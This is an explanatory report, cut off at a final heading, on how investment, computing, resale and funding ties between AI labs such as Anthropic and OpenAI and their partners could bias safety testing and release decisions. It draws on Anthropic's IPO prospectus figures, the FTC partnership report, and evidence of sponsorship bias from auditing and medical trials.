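# Commercial ties between AI labs and their partners, and independent safety judgment

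## What commercial ties are and whose judgment they could affect

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training these models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and a handful of bigger technology companies provide much of both. Some of these companies play several roles at once. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing capacity and resell its models through their cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). A commercial tie is a financial relationship with a lab through investment, computing supply, resale, purchase or research funding, and a partner is a company with a large commercial tie to a lab.

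The labs also decide how to test their models for danger and when a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders do some testing too, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, conclude that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Money from a partner, or from the lab itself, could make the people who judge a model's safety more lenient. The ties are on public record, but there is little evidence about their effect on safety judgments, and the theory of how they might influence those judgments comes largely from medicine and accounting.

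### Conflict of interest and independence

Medicine takes much of its vocabulary for conflicts of interest from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) separated a professional's primary interest, which follows from the duties of the job, from secondary interests such as money. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, built on that work in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgments about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare. For someone testing an AI model, it is an accurate picture of what the model can do and how much harm could follow. Revenue, the next round of investment,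 a promotion and loyalty to colleagues are all secondary. The committee calls most secondary interests legitimate and even desirable within limits. It does not claim that money corrupts more than ambition or friendship does, and says rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate.

On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has a conflict of interest before making any ruling. People with a conflict may be right that money would never sway them, but outsiders can rarely establish another person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Judging the decision on its merits is also difficult, because most of the people it affects cannot assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Both difficulties apply to AI, where few people outside a lab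 can check a claim that a model falls short of some dangerous ability. Calling a lab or an evaluator conflicted therefore describes its situation and does not imply that it is dishonest.

The medical definition of a conflict of interest does not fit companies perfectly. The medical profession has already decided that the patient comes before the fee. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which it offers shares to the public, explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which is a weaker duty than putting one interest first. Some hard choices also involve no conflict of interest. A lab that withholds the details of a biological-weapons test to keep them from terrorists is weighing safety against openness, two primary interests,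 and the committee would call that a conflict of obligation. Withholding the same details to spare a reseller embarrassment would raise a conflict of interest.

Accountants have a related idea, independence, which they divide into two kinds. Independence in fact means judging without influence. Independence in appearance means having no tie that an informed outsider would expect to influence the judgment. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, quote the test that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000. The test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. Moore and colleagues complain that the profession responded to repeated scandals with changes that improved appearances but left the underlying incentives alone. Still, outsiders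 can inspect only appearance, because they can read a contract but can't see whether it influenced someone's judgment. For that reason the Institute of Medicine's committee distrusts the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, which suggests that a visible tie is harmless until somebody proves that it changed a decision.

### Five kinds of tie

Equity, the simplest commercial tie, gives a partner a stake in the lab's commercial success. Amazon, for example, owns part of Anthropic and gains if Anthropic becomes more valuable. Ownership does not always bring control, since Anthropic's non-voting shares are held mainly by what it calls strategic business partners.

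Cloud companies that supply computing to AI labs often invest in them too. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure (張, *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀？*, 2026). Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer-protection regulator, found the same pattern in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), uses the term "circular spending" for arrangements that require a lab to spend a large part of a partner's investment on that partner's cloud.

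In resale, the partner sells the lab's models to customers. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, gets the AI models behind its voice assistant through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for models, rather than directly from a lab. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales this way in 2025, as McEachran (2026) notes in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. In purchase, the partner buys directly from the lab. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, built its "My AI" feature on models it accesses through OpenAI's programming interface.

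Unlike equity or computing supply, research funding usually goes from the lab to the people who study its models, so the researcher, rather than the lab, may fear losing something. Kalkar and colleagues describe labs that commission and pay for outside evaluations, and cite as a recent example the evaluation practice that Anthropic set up with the consulting firm Accenture in 2026.

Anthropic has told investors that its reliance on a few partners may create conflicts of interest. As 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, the company also warned that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might affect how much computing capacity they give it and how hard they promote its models. These concerns are commercial. Whether the same ties also affect safety is a separate question, and the answer depends on which steps of a safety decision they could influence.

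### The decisions before a release

A lab with a new model first chooses its safety evaluations, which test what the model can do, tends to do, or can be pushed into doing. A commercial tie could influence which tests the lab chooses, without anyone falsifying a result. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes the equivalent in laboratory science, where researchers may unconsciously choose, or stick with, approaches likely to give marketable findings. A hypothetical lab whose largest reseller wants a coding agent might test thoroughly for bad code and only lightly for what the agent does with free access to a customer's network. Kalkar and colleagues find that, in practice, labs largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted.

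Next the lab runs the tests or brings in a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models with or without pay. The evaluator depends on the lab for fees in some cases and for access to unreleased models in nearly all. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry that it won't be invited back. Financial auditors face a similar problem. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companies become more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A short testing window also favours a reassuring answer, even when everyone involved is sincere, because testers often need days to find the prompts and tools that reveal a dangerous ability. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints about very short deadlines and restricted access to details of the model. Such limits can have innocent causes, including security and haste, and are not in themselves evidence of a partner's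 influence.

The lab then compares the results with its safety framework, its published rules on which risks trigger which safeguards. This step is the most open to interpretation. The lab has to judge scores near a threshold and odd results, such as a failure that could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers set the task up badly. A team that would welcome a release can look for flaws in every alarming result and accept the reassuring ones unexamined. Each check would be defensible on its own, but choosing which results to check in this way would bias the assessment.

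Managers and the board of directors decide whether and when to release a model, and commercial ties could affect the timing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Because a late release delays revenue, such a clause gives managers a reason to resist a delay for further testing, though the clause alone does not show that anyone has rushed a release. Partners may also influence these decisions. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and that at least one gave the partner advance notice of important decisions. They added that partners had used their rights to varying degrees. The inquiry was about markets and did not cover safety decisions.

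Last, the lab publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Commercial ties could affect what the lab discloses here, because customers of the partner that resells the model may read the card, and a frank account of the model's failings can reduce sales. The lab can leave out a test or describe it too vaguely for readers to act on. Outside evaluators face a similar choice about what to disclose when they need the lab's permission to publish.

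### Deliberate pressure and unconscious bias

A commercial tie can affect judgment through deliberate pressure or, perhaps more often, through unconscious bias. A partner could threaten to withhold computing capacity, or a manager could tell a tester to drop a finding. Such acts leave traces and can be punished under a rule or by a court. Moore and colleagues argue that among auditors, intentional corruption is probably the exception and unconscious bias is far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and scrutinize contrary evidence more closely, even while sincerely trying to be fair. Moore and colleagues call this gradual process "moral seduction".

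Two of its mechanisms are relevant to a release decision. First, people are more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, and a board that receives a recommendation from management is in roughly that position. Second, small concessions tend to grow. An auditor who lets a borderline practice pass one year has to justify that leniency the next year, and so lets a slightly worse practice pass too. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that this is how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A lab that interprets a threshold leniently for one model would face the same temptation with the next.

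Some of this has experimental support. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half the auditors read that they were working for the company being audited, and half for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the instruction was only a line of text about an imaginary client, and the participants had reason to be on their guard because they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the title of the consent form they signed mentioned auditor bias.

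A second experiment tested whether people can set a role aside. Volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, then privately estimated its value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. The form of payment made no significant difference to these private estimates, and even advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their own side. If the same holds for AI evaluators, paying them a flat fee would remove one incentive but not the bias that comes from working for somebody. Only a few dollars were at stake for the volunteers, so the experiment does not rule out that billions would make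 a difference.

Unconscious bias also requires different evidence from deliberate bias. In hearings in 2000, the SEC's commissioners looked for an email or memo proving that an auditor had knowingly slanted a report for the sake of consulting fees, and the industry's lobbyists pointed out that nobody had produced one. Moore and colleagues answer that a person who is unaware of a bias never writes that memo. For the same reason, a lack of incriminating messages inside a lab would be weak evidence that its ties are harmless. But critics can't prove their case from any single decision either. To detect this kind of bias, researchers have to compare many judgments made with a tie against similar judgments made without one. Such comparisons exist for doctors and auditors, but their results can be disputed. For example, studies of whether large consulting fees biased auditors have reached conflicting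 conclusions.

### Why partners may want safer models

Commercial ties could also lead a partner to favour caution over leniency. A cloud company that sells a lab's model to its own customers will hear from them first when the model leaks data or damages their systems, and its own name is on the service. A partner that owns shares in the lab also loses money when the lab does. According to Сизов (2026) in *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that liability for harmful behaviour by its AI could exceed its insurance. Lawsuits on that scale would reduce the value of a partner's investment. Caution can also attract customers, and Fortune (2026) attributes Anthropic's popularity with businesses partly to its focus on AI safety. Partners may have the skill to act on these interests, since some agreements allow a cloud company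 and a lab to place engineers inside each other's firms. A rich and patient investor might also spare a lab from rushing out a model to bring in cash.

Defenders of the auditing firms similarly argued that a firm that depends on its reputation will not risk it for one client. Moore and colleagues accept that firms have an interest in protecting their reputations but doubt that it is strong enough. Legal penalties and disgrace are distant and uncertain, while the benefits of a client's goodwill are immediate. A firm's interests also differ from those of its staff, whose careers may depend on a single client. Arthur Andersen had an internal group responsible for upholding professional standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron.

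A partner's interest in safety probably varies with the kind of harm. It should be strongest for failures that happen quickly, that customers notice and that lawyers can trace to the product. It is weaker for harm that is rare, slow to appear or suffered by people who never bought anything, because the partner bears few of the consequences. The most serious risks that safety frameworks cover, such as help with biological weapons, are largely of this second kind. Partners also differ in what they want from a lab. Google sells its own Gemini models in competition with Claude, so a delay at Anthropic would hurt Google as an investor and reseller but help it as a rival.

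## How far the labs depend on a few partners

A partner can put more pressure on a lab that would struggle to replace it. This dependence is easiest to measure at Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to investors before it went public in November 2026. Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's figures come from several versions of its prospectus: a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, the version Anthropic published on October 26, and a November 2 amendment with third-quarter results. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so outsiders know less about how much it depends on its partners.

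### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, and two customers each paid 12% of that, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (QbitAI, 2026) cites Reuters' account of the draft prospectus for these figures. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) puts the two customers' combined share at nearly a quarter and adds that many of the largest customers had no long-term contract. Anthropic did not name the two. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor, a coding tool, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but nobody has confirmed this. Both products also offer rival labs' models, so either could move its spending quickly.

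In 2026, Anthropic depended less on its largest customers than it had a year earlier. Its revenue for the first nine months reached $33.2 billion, and no customer accounted for more than 10% of it, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026). The five largest paid about 25%, as Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter, customers outside the top five accounted for 79% of revenue. Still, Anthropic had more money at stake with each large customer, because the top five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each over the nine months, roughly three times what either of the two largest paid in all of 2025.

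Economists often measure customer concentration, the degree to which a company's revenue comes from a few buyers, with the Herfindahl index. It is the sum of the squared revenue shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first customer's share of revenue, written as a fraction, and n is the number of customers. A company with a single customer scores 1, and a company with 100 equal customers scores 0.01. Squaring the shares gives large customers much more weight than small ones. One customer with 10% of revenue adds 0.01, while ten customers with 1% each add 0.001 in total.

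In 2025 Anthropic's two largest customers added 0.12² + 0.12² = 0.0288 to the index. Anthropic has not published the separate shares of its top five customers for 2026, but their combined share and the 10% ceiling limit how much they can add. They add the least if each has 5%, which gives 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125. They add the most if two have 10%, one has about 5% and the other two have close to zero, which gives 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0225. In either case, the top five add less in 2026 than the top two did in 2025. The remaining customers probably change the index little. Even if 75 customers with 1% each made up the rest of the revenue, they would add only 0.0075, and Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year.

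By this measure, no single buyer is well placed to pressure Anthropic over a safety decision. Smaller sources of revenue can still create a conflict of interest. Fried notes that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's policies or terms of service. Strictly enforcing those rules would put that revenue, $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at risk.

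### Sales through cloud marketplaces

The index above counts the businesses that use Claude, but many of them buy it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. QbitAI reports that these sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Fried puts the share at nearly 50% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic paid the marketplaces about $351 million in distribution fees for 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales they handled. The marketplaces also collect customers' payments, and 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025 was due to come through them.

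If each marketplace counted as one buyer, the three marketplaces that together account for almost half of Anthropic's revenue would add at least 0.08 to its customer concentration index. That minimum assumes they split the sales evenly, and it is more than three times the most that the top five customers can add.

That figure overstates the marketplaces' power, because the end customer chooses Claude and can in principle buy it directly from Anthropic. But a business that has already set up its accounts, contracts and payments with Amazon has a reason to stay there. Anthropic could therefore lose sales if a marketplace promoted its own models over Claude, even if no customer had decided to leave. QbitAI points out that the marketplace would also lose its commission and annoy customers who want a choice of models.

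### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic depends more on its suppliers than on its customers. Its main obligations are compute commitments, which are contracts to buy future computing capacity. The lab often has to pay for this capacity whether or not it uses it. Published totals for these commitments vary from $475 billion to $895 billion, mostly because people have counted different things.

The draft put the cost of Anthropic's AI buildout at $518 billion over about a decade. Reuters broke down the total in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a story carried by the Utah news site KSL. Anthropic had promised at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. It also owed about $161.2 billion on equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, and might spend up to $84.5 billion with Elon Musk's xAI and more than $20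 billion with the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic said about 80% of the total was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, and the first four amounts make up about that share.

The October prospectus contained larger figures for three of the four cloud suppliers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists the amounts and the terms for leaving.

| Supplier | Draft, $ billion | October prospectus, $ billion | When Anthropic can leave |
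|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or in part if capacity never arrives |
| SpaceXAI (xAI in the draft) | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
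| Total | 337.0 | 389.9 | |

Of the $389.9 billion, $269.4 billion is in three contracts that Anthropic can't easily leave. The rest is a maximum that either side can cut short. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, add deals with smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda and arrive at a minimum of $475 billion for cloud computing. That is less than the draft's $518 billion only because it leaves out chip leases. With those leases, they put the total at up to $750 billion.

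Anthropic had left the total in its table of obligations blank, so other readers of the same prospectus came to different totals. Fried cites an investor's figure of $637 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates roughly $800 billion. The November amendment gave the total as $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and raised Google's minimum again, to $121.3 billion. The new total covers nearly all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not yet begun, and payments run until 2045. Larger deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI account for only about $60 billion of the $377 billion difference from the draft. Much of the $895.4 billion relates to data centres dedicated to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

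The Herfindahl index can also measure concentration among suppliers. If Anthropic's cloud commitments total $475 billion, SpaceXAI has 25% of them, Google 24%, Amazon 23% and Microsoft 9%. The squares of those shares add up to about 0.185, roughly the index of a company with five or six equal suppliers. The top five customers can contribute at most an eighth as much to the customer index.

Having several large suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, because if one threatened to cut Anthropic's capacity, the others might make up part of the loss. But computing power is scarce, and Anthropic expects it to remain the main limit on supply. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on capacity under short-term deals, which it says cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. A lab that lost a major supplier at short notice would look for replacement capacity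 at these higher prices. Anthropic also depends on partners for its dedicated data centres, because it leases Google's chips through Broadcom to run in them.

### Suppliers that also lend and invest

The same suppliers provide some of the money Anthropic will use to pay its bills. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic can ask for a further $20 billion until the end of 2030 if it meets conditions that include revenue targets. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded those targets.

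Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in April and offered to buy up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans that have not converted into shares, because converting them would have taken Amazon past a 12% limit on its ownership. Google's limit is 14.99%, and each company can waive its own limit. AMD has committed in a single arrangement to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and supply it with computing capacity.

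These arrangements reward growth in revenue and computing, and none of the conditions Zinner describes mentions safety. They do not directly punish caution, and a lab that has comfortably beaten its revenue targets could delay a model and still qualify for the money. The targets would matter more if growth slowed, because Anthropic would then need the financing most.

### How commitments make delay expensive

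Anthropic's revenue is much less certain than its spending commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. On September 30, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come and about five times as much, $69.8 billion, in commitments due over the following 12 months. It told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to cover its commitments.

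Committing to computing capacity in advance raises the cost of delaying a release. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion of extra revenue a month. In the third quarter Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, so at the same ratio the model would need about $580 million of computing a month. If Anthropic could rent that capacity only when it needed it, delaying the release by a month for extra testing would lose $1 billion in sales but save $580 million, for a net loss of $420 million. If it had already committed to paying for the capacity and could not use it for anything else, the delay would save nothing and the loss would be the full $1 billion, about 2.4 times as much.

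In practice the difference is probably smaller, because existing models keep selling during a delay and Anthropic can use spare capacity for other work, including research and further safety tests. While computing is scarce, it could also use that capacity to replace some of the costly short-term computing. But customers move their work between labs as new models appear, so a delay might lose existing sales as well as postpone new ones.

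Anthropic's contracts make a delay more expensive, but the company can afford one for now. At the end of September 2026, before it sold shares to the public, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the commitments due in the following year. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz observes that the company still held most of the money it had ever raised. Its position could change after 2027 if revenue grows less than planned.

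Delaying a new Claude model would also hurt some partners more than others. Google would lose as an investor and reseller, but as a supplier it receives its minimum payment regardless of the release date, as long as Anthropic can pay. A partner that only rented out computers under such a contract would have less reason to press for an early release than one that also owned shares.

### OpenAI's partners

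OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Two months earlier, Parekh's newsletter *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (2026) put the figure at $750 billion. AIStockWire counts some deals at their maximum value, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would owe if it needed less capacity.

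Most of OpenAI's commitments are to three suppliers. Oracle has about $300 billion, from the Stargate data-centre project, and Microsoft has $250 billion. Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together, so OpenAI's share is about $138 billion if Anthropic's is $110 billion. On that estimate, the three suppliers hold about 94% of OpenAI's commitments, and the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, is at least 0.32, compared with roughly 0.185 for Anthropic's cloud suppliers. The comparison is rough because the Microsoft figure dates from October 2025 and the two totals include different kinds of contract, but it suggests that OpenAI would find it harder to replace its largest supplier than Anthropic would.

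Several of these companies also own part of OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX are among the companies expected to share the cost of Stargate. Nvidia also profits from selling the chips that fill the data centres OpenAI rents.

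OpenAI's tie to Microsoft has loosened. Under revised terms the two companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can therefore make its partners compete for its business more easily than in 2023, although it now owes them far more.

The suppliers depend on the labs in turn. According to AIStockWire, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in computing contracts it tracks, and all of Oracle's share comes from OpenAI. A supplier in Oracle's position can hardly threaten to stop supplying OpenAI, and it has a strong interest in OpenAI's growth because it may be building data centres that few other customers could fill. As an investor, Amazon has a similar interest in Anthropic's growth. Fortune put the paper value of Amazon's holding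 at about $74 billion when investors valued the whole lab at $380 billion. That valuation had risen to $965 billion by June 2026.

### Rights in the contracts

Contracts can also give a partner access to a lab's decisions. The fullest public account of these rights is the FTC staff report of January 2025. The commission had ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, so its staff could draw on more than the companies had announced. The staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a given right, which protects commercial secrets but makes it hard to tell how common the right is.

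FTC staff found that partners had rights of consultation and control, including the advice and advance notice described earlier. These rights let a partner object before a lab decides. For example, a partner that learns of a planned delay can argue against it in private, and outsiders would see only the final decision.

The staff also found exclusivity rights, which can restrict a lab's choice of cloud provider or sales channels. Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years. The staff warned that partnerships could make it harder for a lab to switch providers, because of the contracts and because engineers adapt the lab's software to one company's systems. A lab that can't leave a partner has less room to refuse its requests on any subject, including safety.

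The other main finding was that partners could receive intellectual property, details of how models and chips performed and financial data that competitors could not get. These information rights could help or harm safety. A cloud company that sees a model's weaknesses early can protect its own customers and may press the lab to fix them. But it also knows more than any outside evaluator about what a delay would cost.

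Some of these terms have since changed, for example in OpenAI's revised agreement with Microsoft, and the report predates most of the commitments in Anthropic's prospectus. It is still good evidence that partners have negotiated for influence as well as a financial return, but it is much less clear how often they use that influence.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google and needs no outside partner of this kind. Google trains and runs Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, and distributes it through products such as its search engine, office software and Android phone system. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, buys computing from others, but AIStockWire counts only $65.2 billion of such contracts, less than a tenth of OpenAI's total. Meta pays for its AI work largely with income from advertising.

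These two labs would look far more independent than Anthropic and OpenAI on the same measures, because the measures cover only ties between separate companies. Google is its lab's investor, supplier of computing and main distributor, and its executives can set the lab's budget and deadlines. The managers of the search business can ask for a new model by a certain date without needing a contract.

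Pressure from a parent company has some advantages for safety. A parent with large profits elsewhere can afford to hold a model back, and its own reputation will take much of the damage if the model does harm. Google DeepMind also has no commitments on the scale of $69.8 billion that it must cover from model sales alone. But its parent competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same users, and it can change the lab's priorities without any outside party's agreement.

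Commercial pressure within a company also leaves less evidence than pressure from an outside partner. Anthropic had to tell investors who its suppliers are, how much it owes them and when it can end the agreements. A division of Google or Meta files no prospectus of its own, and a conversation between two executives at the same company produces no contract for a regulator to request. There is so much public evidence about Anthropic's ties both because it depends on its partners and because it has to disclose those ties. That evidence does not show that its safety judgments face more commercial pressure than those at Google DeepMind or Meta.

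## How sponsorship changes results in medical research

Contracts and accounts show how much an AI lab depends on its partners, but not whether the money changes anyone's judgment about safety. Medicine has the best-measured comparison of work done with and without a commercial tie. Drug companies pay for a large share of clinical trials, governments and universities pay for others, and most published reports name the funder. Researchers can therefore sort trials by funder and check for a sponsorship effect, meaning any difference in results between the groups.

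### How large the gap is

Researchers have published hundreds of papers since the mid-1990s comparing drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The 2017 update, by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors, draws on 75 of these papers, covering more than 8,000 trials.

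Lundh and his co-authors expressed the gap as a risk ratio (or relative risk), which here is the share of sponsored studies with a favourable result divided by the share of other studies with one. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
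| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Suppose half of all independently funded studies find that a treatment works. At a ratio of 1.27, 50% × 1.27 = 63.5% of sponsored studies would find the same, with an interval from 58.5% to 68.5%. If half of independently funded studies also reached favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 50% × 1.34 = 67% of sponsored studies did, with an interval from 59.5% to 75.5%. The ratio of 1.27 can't hold at every baseline, because a baseline of 80% would give 101.6%.

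Readers can use the same ratio to estimate how far to discount a sponsored study. If bias explained the whole gap, about 21% (1 − 1/1.27) of the favourable results in sponsored studies would not have appeared under another funder. The rest would have, but a reader who sees only one study can't tell which group its result belongs to.

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers covered harms, and the interval is wide enough to include both a large bias towards reassuring results and a sizeable bias in the opposite direction.

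Poor scientific method does not seem to explain the gap. Reviewers of medical trials use a standard checklist for risk of bias. It covers how the researchers randomised patients, whether staff could predict which treatment the next patient would get, how many patients dropped out and whether the report left out planned outcomes. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on these points. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lisa Bero, a co-author, told the University of Sydney (2017) that the field had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". Reviewers can use this kind of checklist to judge whether a trial answered its question properly, but not whether the company chose an easy question or how many other trials it ran.

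### Rival drugs, doses and patients

A company that plans a trial chooses what to compare its drug with, and comparing it with something less effective makes a good result more likely. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of company-funded trials, most of which compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products or a different dose of the same drug. None of those comparisons could show that a competitor's drug was better. But using a placebo is not in itself a sign of bias, because regulators often ask for one.

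In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues examined trials that compared different companies' antipsychotics, the drugs that treat schizophrenia. They removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. The sponsor's drug also came out ahead in 19 of the 21 abstracts that had passed peer review, so peer review made no visible difference.

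Trials comparing the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for the trial. A tendency for companies to sponsor only good drugs doesn't easily explain this, since two drugs can't each be better than the other overall. But one drug might control symptoms better while the other causes less weight gain, and each company can design its trial around the measure it expects to favor its own drug.

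Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for design choices that might have helped the sponsor, and dose was the clearest example. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without more benefit. Several later trials still allowed 10 or even 12 milligrams. Others set 4 milligrams as the minimum, so doctors could not go lower when a patient had side effects. Risperidone's manufacturer used ranges such as 2 to 6 milligrams, while its competitors consistently used higher doses. Some trials instead capped olanzapine too low, at 15 milligrams, which ruled out the most effective dose of 20.

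Timing, the choice of patients and the standard for success could also affect results. Doctors have to raise the dose of some antipsychotics gradually, so in a short trial one drug may reach full strength well after the other. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs arrived, so patients who had already failed to improve on it could enter trials comparing it with a newer drug. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded these patients. Some trials counted a drug as equivalent to its rival if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect.

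Any of these choices could have a legitimate reason, and Heres and colleagues call their own analysis speculative. Only repeating the trial with a different dose could show that the original dose decided the outcome. Heres and colleagues thought most of the problems were subtle and saw no attempt to mislead. They also praised the industry's methods, which were often better than those of independent researchers. The nine trials in their collection without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, often too few to detect a difference between two effective drugs. Among other remedies, they proposed that a company planning a trial ask its competitor which dose to use.

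### Missing and rewritten results

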